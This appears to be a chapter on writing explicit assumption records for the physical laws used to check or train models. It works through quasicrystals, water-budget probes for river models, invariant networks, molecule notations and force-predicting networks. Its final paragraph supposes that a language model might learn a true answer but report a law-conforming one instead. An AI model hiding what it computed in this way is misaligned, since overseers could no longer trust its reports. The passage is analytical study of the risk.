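It follows from Duhem's argument that whoever writes a constraint should list the assumptions behind it. When an output fails the check, somebody has to find the false assumption, which is much easier with a list. The best time to make the list is before the model has produced anything, when nobody has a stake in excusing or condemning a particular answer.

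### The record to keep for each law

The sealed-vessel check, which compares the weight of a reaction's predicted products with the weight of its reactants, might have this record:

| Field | Question | Entry for the weighing check |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | What does the law claim? | The products weigh the same as the reactants |
| Premises | What must be true for the claim to follow? | Nothing enters or leaves the vessel, and no nuclear reactions occur |
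| Scope | Where, and how precisely, has anyone tested it? | Chemical reactions, weighed to about one part in a million |
| Measured quantities | Which numbers stand for the law's terms? | Balance readings for everything put in; predicted masses of all products, gases included |
| Tolerance | How large a mismatch counts as a violation? | One part in ten thousand |
| Evidence | Why do experts believe it? | Two centuries of weighing, and relativity, which implies that chemical changes in mass are too small for a balance to detect |
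| Counter-evidence | What would count against it? | A mismatch that remains after a second balance has checked the reactants and a radiation counter has found nothing |

Premises and scope are easy to confuse. A premise is a condition that the law needs, and a reviewer can check it in the case at hand. Scope is the range of cases in which people have tested the law. A law can fail outside its scope for a reason nobody has thought of, and a list of premises would not include that reason. Parity conservation failed in this way, and a record of its scope would have shown that nobody had tested it for the weak force.

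The tolerance has to cover both measurement error and the law's own inexactness. When methane burns and the heat escapes, the contents of the vessel lose about one part in ten billion of their mass, because energy has mass. So conservation of mass is never exactly true for a reaction that gives off heat, but the discrepancy is a million times smaller than the tolerance.

Mistakes in the measured quantities are harder to see. For example, conservation of mass applies to all the water that falls on a river's catchment, but a rain gauge records only the water it catches. This difference matters when a river model has to conserve water.

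Experts may struggle to fill in the last field. If they can't think of any observation that would count against a law, the law may be a definition or a theorem, and they should instead record what would show that its premises don't hold.

### Theorems, tested laws and rules of thumb

Logical truths and theorems cannot fail when their premises hold. If a bill must either pass or fail, and a model's probabilities for the two outcomes add up to 1.1, the model has made a mistake, however good its record. But if "fail" means that members vote the bill down, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 may be right, because the legislature can also adjourn without voting. Someone who finds that an output violates a theorem should check the program, the data and each premise, and reject the output if all of them are sound.

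In physics, a "no-go theorem" is a proof that some approach cannot work. Dardashti's *No-go Theorems* (2021) notes that such proofs have stopped whole research programmes. They also depend on assumptions, so they can point to loopholes, as the *no-go theorem* entry in nLab, a mathematicians' wiki, observes. Dropping an assumption led to new results in crystallography and, in 2026, in calculations of how gluons scatter.

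If a model's output breaks a tested law well inside the law's scope, the output is probably wrong, because it contradicts many careful measurements. Outside that scope the law is an extrapolation, so a violation is a reason to run an experiment. The scope also includes the level of precision at which the law holds. Newton's law of gravity, for example, predicts Mercury's orbit closely but not exactly.

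People who use a rule of thumb, such as the rule that sprint records never get slower, expect exceptions. A violation is a reason to look more closely, but rejecting every violation discards correct answers. The written record of the rule should include how often it fails, if known.

People often treat a constraint as more certain than it is. A theorem describes an ideal object, and applying it in the laboratory means assuming that the real object is of that kind. That assumption may be only a tested law, or less, even though the resulting constraint looks like a theorem. Crystallographers made this mistake with fivefold symmetry.

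### Why a repeating pattern cannot have fivefold symmetry

In 1980, crystallography textbooks ruled out fivefold symmetry with a short proof that no crystal could look the same after a turn of 72 degrees, a fifth of a full circle.

Certain shifts, or translations, move a flat periodic pattern of atoms exactly onto itself. Because the atoms are separate, these shifts can't be arbitrarily small, and each one is a sum of whole-number multiples of two basic shifts, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The set of all these shifts is the pattern's lattice.

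Now suppose that a rotation $R$ also moves the pattern onto itself. Rotating the pattern backwards, shifting it by $b_1$ and rotating it forwards again has the same effect as a single shift by $Rb_1$. Each of the three steps leaves the pattern unchanged, so $Rb_1$ belongs to the lattice, and so does $Rb_2$. Therefore

$$Rb_1 = m_{11}b_1 + m_{21}b_2, \qquad Rb_2 = m_{12}b_1 + m_{22}b_2,$$

where all four coefficients are whole numbers. They form the matrix of $R$ in terms of the basic shifts. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, here $m_{11} + m_{22}$, and so it is a whole number.

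The trace of a rotation is the same whichever pair of axes describes it. With ordinary perpendicular axes, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix},$$

whose trace is $2\cos\theta$. So $2\cos\theta$ must be a whole number, and since it lies between −2 and 2, there are only five possibilities.

| $2\cos\theta$ | Angle | Symmetry |
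|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | none |
| 1 | 60° | sixfold |
| 0 | 90° | fourfold |
| −1 | 120° | threefold |
| −2 | 180° | twofold |

For fivefold symmetry, $2\cos 72° \approx 0.618$, and for tenfold symmetry, $2\cos 36° \approx 1.618$. Neither is a whole number, so no periodic pattern can have either symmetry. In three dimensions the trace is $1 + 2\cos\theta$, so the same rotational symmetries are allowed.

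The proof needs periodicity because only in a lattice can every shift be written as a whole-number combination of the basic ones. It also needs space to have two or three dimensions. Fivefold symmetry is possible in four dimensions, where a rotation can turn one plane by 72° and another by 144° at the same time, giving a trace of 0.618 − 1.618 = −1, a whole number.

### An alloy with ten spots in a ring

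Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist, was visiting the National Bureau of Standards near Washington in 1982 to study rapidly cooled alloys. He made one by pouring molten aluminium and manganese, six atoms to one, onto a cool, spinning disk. On 8 April he passed an electron beam through a grain of it and saw sharp spots in rings of ten. He wrote "10 Fold ???" in his notebook. When he tilted the sample he found other axes of symmetry, and together they matched an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and six fivefold axes. (A fivefold axis produces a tenfold pattern of spots.)

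Sharp spots appear when waves scattered by atoms far apart in the solid reinforce one another, which requires order over long distances. As Physics Today's *Forbidden fivefold symmetry may indicate quasicrystal phase* explained in February 1985, the conventional wisdom was that only a crystal could produce them. The argument against Shechtman's pattern therefore had two steps:

1. A solid that produces sharp spots is periodic.
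2. A periodic solid has no fivefold or tenfold symmetry.

Step 2 is the theorem. Step 1 was a generalisation from seventy years of X-ray experiments, and it was false.

Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt at the University of Pennsylvania had been working on a counterexample without knowing about the alloy. In their structure, the gaps between successive planes of points are either long (L) or short (S), and their order comes from repeatedly replacing every L with LS and every S with L. Starting from L, this gives LS, LSL, LSLLS, LSLLSLSL and so on. The structure is ordered because this rule fixes every gap, however far away. It never repeats, because the ratio of long gaps to short ones approaches the golden ratio, 1.618…, which is irrational, and a repeating block would make the ratio a fraction. Levine and Steinhardt calculated that such a structure would produce sharp spots with the forbidden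 symmetry, in a pattern that closely matched Shechtman's. They named the new kind of solid a quasicrystal.

The alloy did not contradict the theorem, because it was not periodic. Yet *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Shechtman's Nobel Prize, calls the alloy a clear violation of the proof. It also explains how the alloy fits the mathematics. Icosahedral symmetry is compatible with periodicity in six dimensions, and projecting a six-dimensional lattice into three dimensions produces a quasicrystal.

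### How other scientists received it

According to Munro's *Quasicrystals*, a history of the discovery, John Cahn, who had invited Shechtman to the Bureau, told him that the crystals were twins and to go away. Twins are ordinary crystals that have grown together at an angle. Five of them arranged like slices of a pie can imitate fivefold symmetry. If Shechtman's crystals were twins, both steps of the argument would still hold, and the apparent violation would come from the sample.

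The twinning explanation was also easy to test. If twins cause the pattern, a beam too narrow to cover all of them shouldn't produce the whole pattern. *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (Physics Today, 2011) reports that Shechtman narrowed the beam to about 20 nanometres and the whole pattern remained. (Munro puts the smallest region at about 10 nanometres.) By the end of the day Shechtman was sure that he wasn't looking at twins, though he didn't know what the structure was.

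Convincing others took years. The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected the first manuscript as unlikely to interest physicists, and a shorter version came out in *Physical Review Letters* in November 1984, two and a half years after the observation. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, liked to say that there were no quasicrystals, only "quasiscientists". According to a press release from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2011), Shechtman was told to leave his research group while defending the result.

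The sceptics had some good arguments. The grains were too small for X-ray diffraction, which is more precise, and rapid cooling left defects that blurred the spots. A periodic crystal could look almost icosahedral if its repeating unit was large enough, and Pauling proposed a unit of about a thousand atoms. Unlike Levine and Steinhardt, Shechtman and his colleague Ilan Blech thought the alloy was a kind of glass, with icosahedral clusters that all faced the same way but didn't sit in regular positions. Shechtman was right about the symmetry, but his first explanation of it was wrong.

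In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan found an alloy of aluminium, copper and iron that stayed icosahedral even when cooled slowly, so it could grow into large, nearly perfect grains. The grains' diffraction spots were too sharp for the glass model, and a periodic crystal would have needed a repeating unit of hundreds of thousands of atoms to produce them. Most of the remaining sceptics then dropped their objections.

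### The same constraint written twice

Suppose an expert in 1980 had to write a constraint for a model that predicts diffraction patterns. The middle column shows what the expert would probably have written, and the right column adds the missing premise.

| Field | As a 1980 expert would have written it | With the premise stated |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | No crystal has fivefold symmetry | A solid that repeats periodically in three dimensions has only twofold, threefold, fourfold and sixfold axes |
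| Premises | None listed | The solid is periodic |
| Measured quantities | Symmetry of the sharp spots | Symmetry of the sharp spots, plus separate evidence of periodicity |
| Class | Theorem | Theorem, applied through a tested law: sharp spots come from periodic solids |
| Reading of a sharp fivefold pattern | The prediction is wrong, or the sample is twinned | As before, or the solid is not periodic |
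| Counter-evidence | None | A sharp fivefold pattern from a region too small to hold twins |

A model that correctly predicted the pattern of Shechtman's alloy would have failed both versions of the check. Its supervisors would have had no reason to look further under the first version, but under the second they would have known which assumption to examine and which experiment to run.

An expert in 1980 could have written the second version. Crystallographers already knew of solids that were not strictly periodic, because a ripple ran through the lattice with a wavelength that never fitted a whole number of repeats. They had inferred such structures in metals as early as 1927. But Lifshitz (2007) explains in *What is a crystal?* that they regarded these as slightly modified periodic structures and continued to treat "ordered" and "periodic" as synonyms. He suspects that many researchers before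 Shechtman saw forbidden patterns and dismissed them as artefacts. Stating the premise would have made periodicity easier to question, but would not have guaranteed that anyone questioned it.

Passing the check also doesn't show that a solid is periodic, because some quasicrystals have only the symmetries that the theorem allows.

### A new definition of "crystal"

Before 1992, the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) defined a crystal as a substance whose atoms, molecules or ions form a regularly ordered pattern that repeats in three dimensions. Shechtman's alloy wasn't a crystal under that definition, so the statement "no crystal has fivefold symmetry" remained true. In 1992 an IUCr commission redefined a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram". This definition includes quasicrystals, so the statement is now false, even though the theorem and the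 alloys haven't changed. A constraint should therefore specify which definitions of its terms apply.

Lifshitz quotes István Hargittai, who called the discovery "legalistic" because the alloy broke a human classification. That is only partly fair. The definition was a convention, but the belief that sharp spots require periodicity was a claim about the world that experiments could refute.

The new definition describes a measurement but does not specify which arrangements of atoms can produce that result, because nobody knew them all. This made the definition hard to teach. *Change to the definition of "crystal"* (Brock, 2021) describes how the IUCr's nomenclature commission added a second definition, based on long-range order among the atoms. All 39 members who voted supported it, but they agreed that it was an interim solution.

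### Setting a tolerance with models built to fail

A written constraint can itself be tested before anyone relies on it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, did this for computer models of rivers. HydroTuring is a set of 37 tests, which they call probes, of whether a model conserves mass, energy and momentum. The main mass probe feeds a model ten years of invented weather and checks the water budget. In its simplest form,

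$$P - E - Q = \Delta S,$$

where $P$ is rain and snow, $E$ is evaporation, $Q$ is runoff into the river and $\Delta S$ is the change in the water stored in soil, snow and groundwater. A model fails if the two sides differ by more than 5% of the total precipitation.

The researchers check each probe on reference models, some of which obey the law exactly and must pass, while others have a deliberate defect and must fail. On the water budget, the exact models were off by less than three parts in a thousand trillion, which is rounding error, and a model built to lose 15% of its water failed on all 20 sets of weather. Of 22 other models that reported a full budget, the worst had an error of 2.5%. Any tolerance between 2.6% and 15% would have given the same verdicts, so the researchers kept the 5% that engineers conventionally use. They describe their tolerances as conventions, and at 5% a model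 that lost 4% of its water would pass.

The leaky model also shows why accuracy can't replace such a check. When the researchers fitted it to a record of river flow, it scored 0.93 on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. An otherwise similar model that kept all its water scored 0.97. Both count as very good under a widely used guideline, which sets the threshold at 0.75.

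One probe can mix constraints of different classes. In the warming probe, making the air 3 °C warmer must reduce runoff by at least a tenth of the extra evaporation the warmer air could cause. The direction of the change follows from physics, but the researchers chose the threshold of a tenth. A flood-forecasting neural network got the direction right every time but fell below the threshold on three of five sets of weather. In the run that the paper reports in detail, runoff fell by 0.088 of the extra potential evaporation, short of the required 0.10. That failure is much weaker evidence of a flaw in the network than getting the direction wrong would have been.

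### Laws that a model's outputs cannot test

The flood-forecasting network, which comes from the same line as a global forecasting system published in 2024, outputs only runoff and river discharge. Without evaporation and storage, nobody can check whether its water budget balances. Many different amounts of the two would balance the budget for the same runoff.

Li and colleagues could score the network on only 11 of the 37 probes. It passed 5 and failed 6. Of the other 26, 24 needed outputs that the network doesn't produce, and 2 conflicted with its inputs or time step. HydroTuring records these as "not applicable", separately from passes and failures. A report that listed only the violations would make the network appear to have obeyed the law on those 26 probes.

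The problem is common. Across all 32 models, 579 of the 1,184 model-probe combinations had no verdict, 499 of them because of missing outputs. For the energy probes, the share was 84%.

The six failures also need interpretation. When the researchers scaled the largest storm up to ten times its size, the network predicted that only 35 of the 526 extra millimetres of rain would run off, although the soil could hold at most 320. That looks like a real error about extreme floods. The network also predicted very different runoff for the same weather in hourly and daily steps, because it has no input for step length and treated each hourly rate as a day's rain. That error won't affect a forecaster who uses only daily data. Li and colleagues add that the catchment and weather are invented, so they can't always tell broken physics from unfamiliar conditions. The verdicts can also depend on the software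 that connects a model to the probes. For another model, one reasonable choice about a missing input changed two verdicts.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues recommend that models report more quantities, but an added output helps only if the model does not calculate it from the law under test. One of their broken reference models sets its stored water to whatever amount makes the budget balance. It passes the balance check perfectly but fails a separate check on how much water the soil can hold. They set aside an early design for a river-channel probe for a similar reason, because both sides of its equation would have come from the model's own outputs. The record's entry for measured quantities should therefore give the source of each number, and at least one number should come from outside the model.

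## What training does to a model when the law it enforces is wrong

Training a model to follow a wrong law changes the model, so it may never give the true answer. If a reviewer only checks the model's answers against the law, the model stays the same, and the true answer still appears, marked as a violation that somebody can revisit later. How far training suppresses the true answer depends on how strictly it enforces the law and how much evidence against the law the training data contain.

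### What a penalty does to a single estimate

Suppose a model has to estimate one quantity $t$, such as a drug's effect on a symptom score, and accepted theory gives its value as $L$. The training data hold $n$ observations with average $m$, and the noise in each has standard deviation $s$. Training with a soft constraint looks for the $t$ that minimises

$$\frac{n(m-t)^2}{s^2} + w(t-L)^2.$$

The first term measures the misfit to the data, the second is the penalty for departing from the law, and the weight $w$ sets how strict the penalty is. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $t$ is zero:

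$$-\frac{2n(m-t)}{s^2} + 2w(t-L) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{n\,m + ws^2 L}{n + ws^2}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the data and the law. The data have weight $n$ and the law has weight $ws^2$, so the penalty has the same effect as $ws^2$ extra observations, all exactly equal to $L$.

Suppose that, according to theory, the drug does nothing ($L = 0$), but its true effect is 1, with $s = 2$ and $w = 9$. The law then has the same weight as 36 observations. Four real observations that average 1 give an estimate of 4/40, or 10% of the true effect. A hundred such observations give 100/136, about 74%, and reaching 90% takes 324.

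That is less serious when data are scarce, because the average of four such noisy observations is unreliable. The table compares typical errors (root mean square, over many repetitions of the experiment) with and without the penalty. The last column gives the error with the penalty if the theory were right and the drug did nothing.

| Observations | Average estimate | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Error with penalty, if the law were true |
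|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With four observations, even the false law slightly improves the estimate. In general, the penalty reduces the expected squared error when

$$(\text{true value} - L)^2 < \frac{2}{w} + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

In this example the penalty stops helping at the sixth observation. With plenty of data the last term vanishes, and the penalty helps only if the law is off by less than $\sqrt{2/w}$, which is 0.47 here. So whoever picks $w$ is assuming something about how wrong the law could be, perhaps without realizing it. In Bayesian terms, a weight of 9 is a prior centered on $L$ with a standard deviation of 1/3, and the drug's true effect is three standard deviations from $L$.

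The relevant $n$ is the number of measurements made in the conditions where the law fails. A law is most likely to fail outside its scope, which is also where measurements are scarcest. A model trained in 1955 with a penalty for breaking parity could have had thousands of data points on electromagnetism and none that tested parity in beta decay. When $n = 0$, no data offset the penalty, so the solution is $t = L$ for any positive weight, and reducing the weight doesn't help.

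Pure label-free training is the case $n = 0$ everywhere. In practice, a constraint usually ties several outputs together and leaves the rest open, and the model gets other information from its inputs or its pretraining. Stewart and Ermon's network could detect from the video when the object rose and fell, but it learned how far the object moved only from the law of gravity, so nothing in its training could have exposed the misprint.

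A neural network estimates many quantities with shared parameters, so the formula is only a guide to what happens inside one. In practice, two features of training tend to give the law more influence than the formula suggests. A program can check a law on any number of unlabelled or invented inputs, so the penalty may apply at thousands of points for every labelled one. And if the law holds on all the labelled inputs, training on the labels also leads the network to extend it to inputs where it fails.

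### Networks that cannot break a false symmetry

As $w$ grows without limit, the estimate approaches $L$ however many observations there are, and a hard constraint has the same effect. Most hard constraints in neural networks fix a relation between outputs instead of a value, most commonly a symmetry. An *invariant* network gives the same output for an input and all its transformed versions, such as a picture and its mirror image. Engineers build networks this way because one training example then counts for all its versions. If the symmetry is false for some input, two of its versions have different correct outputs, and the network must get at least one of them wrong.

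Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved how large that error must be. Call the inputs that the symmetry turns into one another an *orbit*. An invariant classifier has to give a whole orbit one label, so the best it can do is choose the label that covers the most probability and accept errors on the rest. If $f(x)$ is the true label of $x$ and $p(x)$ its probability, the unavoidable error in an orbit $O$ is

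$$k(O) = \min_y \sum_{x \in O,\; f(x) \neq y} p(x),$$

and the network's total error rate is at least the sum of $k(O)$ over all orbits. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.)

Their example has four points in two pairs, and the symmetry swaps the members of each pair. The points in one pair have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different labels. The points in the other pair have the same label and a combined probability of 0.3. The classifier does best by giving both points in the first pair the label of the likelier one. It then always gets the other point wrong, so its error rate is at least 0.3. A flexible enough network reaches this bound exactly, and more training data can't reduce the error further.

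When the output is a number, the best single answer for an orbit is the average of the true values in it, and the squared error that remains is their variance:

$$\text{error} \geq \sum_O p(O)\,\mathrm{Var}_O(f).$$

Suppose a parity-respecting network were trained to predict how many electrons Wu's cobalt emits in a given direction. Suppose also that the true relative rates are 1.2 when the nuclear spins point the opposite way and 0.8 when they point the same way, and that both cases are equally common in the data. The network would obey parity by predicting 1.0 for both, with a squared error of 0.04. The only sign that parity was violated would be a training error that stopped falling at 0.04, which a physicist could easily attribute to noise.

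Wang and colleagues checked their bounds on networks that classify an image the same way after quarter turns and reflections. Half a turn changes a printed 6 into a 9, so such a network should get at most half of the 6s and 9s right, and at most 90% of all digits. It got 92.5% of all digits right, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network, and its accuracy was 63% on 6s and 76% on 9s. They suspect it exceeded the limit because an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits the overall drop in accuracy was smaller (96.2% against 98.2%), but it also affected digits other than 6 and 9. Accuracy on 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a flipped handwritten 2 can look like a 5.

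They also trained a network to control a robot arm under forced mirror symmetry. One task was to stack a triangle on a cube, which works equally well in mirror image. The other was to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, so the mirror image is wrong. If a share $c$ of the tasks is stacking, the theory puts the constrained network's highest possible success rate at $0.5 + 0.5c$. Its actual success rate stayed close to that limit as the mixture changed, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

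By this calculation, a false symmetry adds no error if the transformed inputs never occur, because the model then can't get them wrong. It can even help. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, showed networks two pictures of three toy ducks and asked how far the ducks had turned between them. Because the ducks were seen at an angle, turning the picture wasn't the same as turning the ducks. Networks with rotational symmetry built in still beat ordinary ones, particularly with little training data. The 2023 paper has a counterexample, in which the left and right sides of the robot's workspace were different shades of grey, so no scene was ever the mirror image of another. The network constrained to mirror symmetry sorted correctly 71.5% of the time and the ordinary one 99.5%, because the constraint had removed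 the easy way of telling left from right.

### River models with a strict water budget

Rivers conserve mass, but rainfall and flow records contain errors, so a water budget computed from them may not balance. Traditional river models apply conservation of mass to these records anyway, while an ordinary neural network isn't forced to. The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that this might be one reason neural networks predict river flow better than traditional models do.

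Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this with a network that conserves water by design. It is a variant of the LSTM, a type of network that reads a series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. In the variant, the memory cells hold water, in millimetres. If $c_{t-1}$ is the water stored yesterday and $x_t$ is today's rain, then

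$$m_t = R_t c_{t-1} + i_t x_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The network learns how to set $R_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ from the weather. The entries of $i_t$ always add up to one, and so does each column of $R_t$, so $m_t$ contains all of the old water and all of the new. The fractions in $o_t$ then divide it into water that leaves ($h_t$) and water that stays ($c_t$). The network discards part of the outflow as losses, which stand for evaporation and seepage, and the rest is the predicted river. It can divide the water however it likes, but it can never send more down the river than the rain record and the initial storage supply.

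The researchers ran the experiment on 530 catchments in the United States with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. Their long-term totals differ, mostly in the east, where Daymet tends to show more rain, so at least one of them is wrong. The researchers trained the free LSTM and the mass-conserving one each on all the catchments together. They calibrated the third model, Sacramento, separately for each catchment. It is a conventional design with a few water stores and fixed equations. Efficiency in the table is the Nash–Sutcliffe measure. Mutual information measures how much knowing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the observed flow.

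| Measure | Rainfall data | Free network | Mass-conserving network | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median efficiency | Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Median efficiency | NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information | Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information | NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Measured by efficiency, the constraint accounts for a twelfth of the gap between the free network and the Sacramento model with Daymet rainfall, and for none of it with NLDAS. On a related score, the free network did better in 323 catchments and the constrained one in 208 with Daymet, but with NLDAS the constrained network did better in 282 and the free one in 249. Frame and colleagues conclude that Beven was right that conservation laws generally harm prediction, but that this explains only a small part of the neural networks' advantage. The first conclusion is debatable because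 the constrained network did better in more catchments with NLDAS, and the second because the constraint accounts for about two fifths of the gap in mutual information on either dataset.

A true law can hurt predictions in this way because the constraint applies to recorded rain and snow. Imagine a mountain catchment that receives 1,000 mm of rain and snow a year, of which 400 mm evaporates and 600 mm runs off. If the gauges miss a tenth of the rain and snow, the record shows 900 mm. The constrained network can still predict 600 mm of runoff, but only by underestimating evaporation at 300 mm. If wind blows so much snow past the gauges that they catch only half the total, the record shows 500 mm, and no setting of the network's fractions can produce 600 mm of runoff. An unconstrained network can learn from similar catchments that the river carries more water than the gauges record, so it can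 give the correct answer even though that answer breaks the written constraint.

Errors that overstate rain do less damage, since the network can always treat the surplus water as losses. That may be why the constrained network handled Daymet, which probably overstates rain in the east. The Sacramento model predicted far too much flow in the eastern half of the country from the same data. Both networks predicted better from Daymet than from the less biased NLDAS. Daymet's errors vary systematically by location, so a flexible model can learn to correct them.

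Another experiment supports the idea that missing inflow is part of the problem. *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* (2025) describes a network with an extra channel that lets water enter or leave the budget. Across 531 catchments, this network beat the version that strictly conserves mass, but it did not beat the unconstrained one. In the western states, the channel's advantage suggested that rivers were receiving water from sources other than recorded precipitation.

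A network can also obey the water budget and still get the hydrology wrong. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a conserving network that tracks water on a grid across a snowy basin in Colorado. Its predictions of flow at the gauges were competitive. But when the researchers checked its stored water, they found that it removed the winter snow from the system early, whereas real snow stays on the mountains until spring.

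### Floods, and catchments with short records

In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) expected a conservation law to be most useful in extreme conditions, where a network has no examples to copy. They reasoned that a network without the law can lose the water from an unusually large storm, while a network that conserves water has to store it or release it. They trained both networks only on years whose largest flood was of a size that occurs at least once every five years on average, and tested them on years with bigger floods.

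The constraint made the predictions worse. In the preprint, the median efficiency in the big-flood years was 0.81 for the free network, 0.77 for the constrained one and 0.66 for the Sacramento model. The paper later received a corrigendum, which the journal asks readers to read first, so the exact figures need some caution. The paper gives no cause. If gauges or averaging miss part of the heaviest rain, the constrained network would have too little water to predict a large enough flood, but this is only a guess.

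Frame and colleagues then argue that a constraint can add value to a data-driven model only when it helps the optimisation, because a constraint only removes options and a flexible network could have found the same solution without it. They define optimisation very broadly, and the drug example shows why they need to. The optimisation in that example was easy, since a formula gives the exact minimum, but with four observations the law still reduced the error by damping the noise. A restriction is valuable when there are too few data to rule out the bad options on their own.

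Later river tests fit that account. *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* (2024), a preprint, trained a separate network for each catchment instead of pooling them. With only three years of training data, the water-balance constraint made results vary less between random starting points in 450 catchments (85%). It also improved predictions in 318 catchments (67%) for networks trained on the driest years and tested on the wettest. A referee objected that LSTMs need many catchments to work well, so the unconstrained networks in the comparison probably performed worse than they could have. That is a fair criticism of the claim that constraints improve river models in general, but somebody with one river and three years of records may have only such a network as an alternative to the constrained one.

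### Invalid molecules that improve a chemical model

Chemists often write molecules as strings of characters so that a language model can learn to generate new ones. In SMILES, the most common notation, a string can be invalid, for example because it opens a ring without closing it or gives a carbon atom five bonds instead of the usual four. In a newer notation, SELFIES, every string gives a valid molecule, because the decoder applies the bonding rules as it reads and changes or drops any bond that would break them. This hard constraint looks like a pure gain, because an invalid molecule is useless.

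Michael Skinnider compared models trained on the two notations in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (2024). After he discarded the invalid strings, the SMILES models reproduced the variety of molecules in the training data better than the SELFIES models did. The SMILES models had given most of the invalid strings a low probability, so discarding them removed many of the worst guesses. The SELFIES decoder instead turns a model's bad guesses into valid molecules, which stay in the output even though they don't resemble the training data. These molecules had too few aromatic rings, for example. When Skinnider switched off the decoder's bonding rules and discarded the invalid molecules that resulted, the SELFIES models' results improved.

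The bonding rules were right about every invalid string, and none was a chemical discovery. The models still did better when they could break the rules, because a violation was evidence that a guess was poor. Enforcing the rules inside the decoder destroyed that evidence, whereas filtering afterwards used it. This is a reason for an overseer to check a model's outputs against a law rather than build the law into the model, even when nobody doubts the law.

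### Molecular simulations that gain energy from nothing

Simulations of moving atoms are the clearest case on the other side. A simulation computes the force on each atom, moves every atom a tiny step and repeats this, often millions of times. In real molecules the forces come from an energy $E$ that depends on the atoms' positions $x$, and $F = -\nabla E$, so the force on each atom points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. A network can compute forces the same way, by predicting the energy and differentiating it. Several recent networks skip the energy and predict the forces directly, which is faster.

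The total energy $H$ is $E$ plus the energy of motion. As the atoms move with velocities $v$ under the forces $F$, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = v \cdot (F + \nabla E).$$

If the network computes the force $F$ as $-\nabla E$, the work done around any closed loop is zero, however inaccurate its energy $E$ is. If it predicts $F$ separately, any mismatch between $F$ and $-\nabla E$ can add or remove energy at every step. An atom circling at radius $r$ with a spurious force $\varepsilon$ along its path gains $2\pi r\varepsilon$ of energy on each lap, and a million times that after a million laps. A test that compares predicted forces with correct ones on single snapshots would show only the tiny error $\varepsilon$.

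Filippo Bigi, Marcel Langer and Michele Ceriotti examined such networks in *The dark side of the forces* (2024). They found that simulations became unstable in several ways, and that searches for a molecule's resting shape might not settle properly, since without an energy there is no well-defined lowest point. Networks can learn rotational symmetry reasonably well from data, but they found energy conservation hard to learn, monitor and correct afterwards. They suggest using the fast direct forces together with a conserving model rather than on their own.

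Researchers still disagree about how much it matters in practice that a fast model is slightly inconsistent, though neither side claims that real molecules gain energy from nothing. *Orb-v3: atomistic simulation at scale* (2025), which describes a later family of networks, reported that the direct-force versions can predict physical properties accurately, including some that depend on fine details of the energy surface.

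The river and molecular constraints both come from undisputed conservation laws, but they use quantities from different sources. The river budget compares the prediction with a rain gauge, so a faulty gauge makes the written constraint false. The molecular constraint relates a network's forces to its own energy, so a bad measurement can't make it false, and a violation is almost always a fault in the model. Because the constraint involves no measurements, a network can satisfy it and still predict the wrong energies.

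### Three ways to lose a true answer

Training can cost a model a true answer that breaks a law in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The model may be unable to represent the right answer. This happened to the image networks that had to label a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same, and it would happen to a mass-conserving network on a river that carries more water than the gauges recorded. These losses are the best documented, since theory predicts their size and experiments come close to the prediction. More training data and better optimisation can't repair them, so somebody has to change the design, for instance by adding a channel for unrecorded water.

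A model that could represent the answer may still never learn it. The drug estimate with four observations is one example, and label-free training under a false law is another. In one version of the duck experiments, the researchers reversed the correct answer whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one, which made the rotation symmetry false. A network with the symmetry built in could score at most 62.5%, and it scored about that. (The answer is unaffected for two of the eight possible rotations, and for the other six the network can be right only half the time, which gives 2/8 + 3/8.) The researchers then took an ordinary network, which could represent the right answers, and trained it on extra rotated copies of the pictures with the answers left unchanged. Its accuracy fell as well, because the training examples had taught it the false symmetry. If there is some evidence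 from the places where the law fails, adding more of it or lowering the penalty weight can undo this kind of loss.

In the third case, the model learns the answer but also learns not to report it. A penalty applies to outputs, so a network could compute the true value internally and then shift it to match the law. This is most plausible for a large language model that learned the answer in pretraining and was later rewarded for agreeing with the law. None of the river, image, chemistry or molecular experiments shows this. Those networks mostly learned their task from scratch, and the researchers weren't looking for hidden answers.

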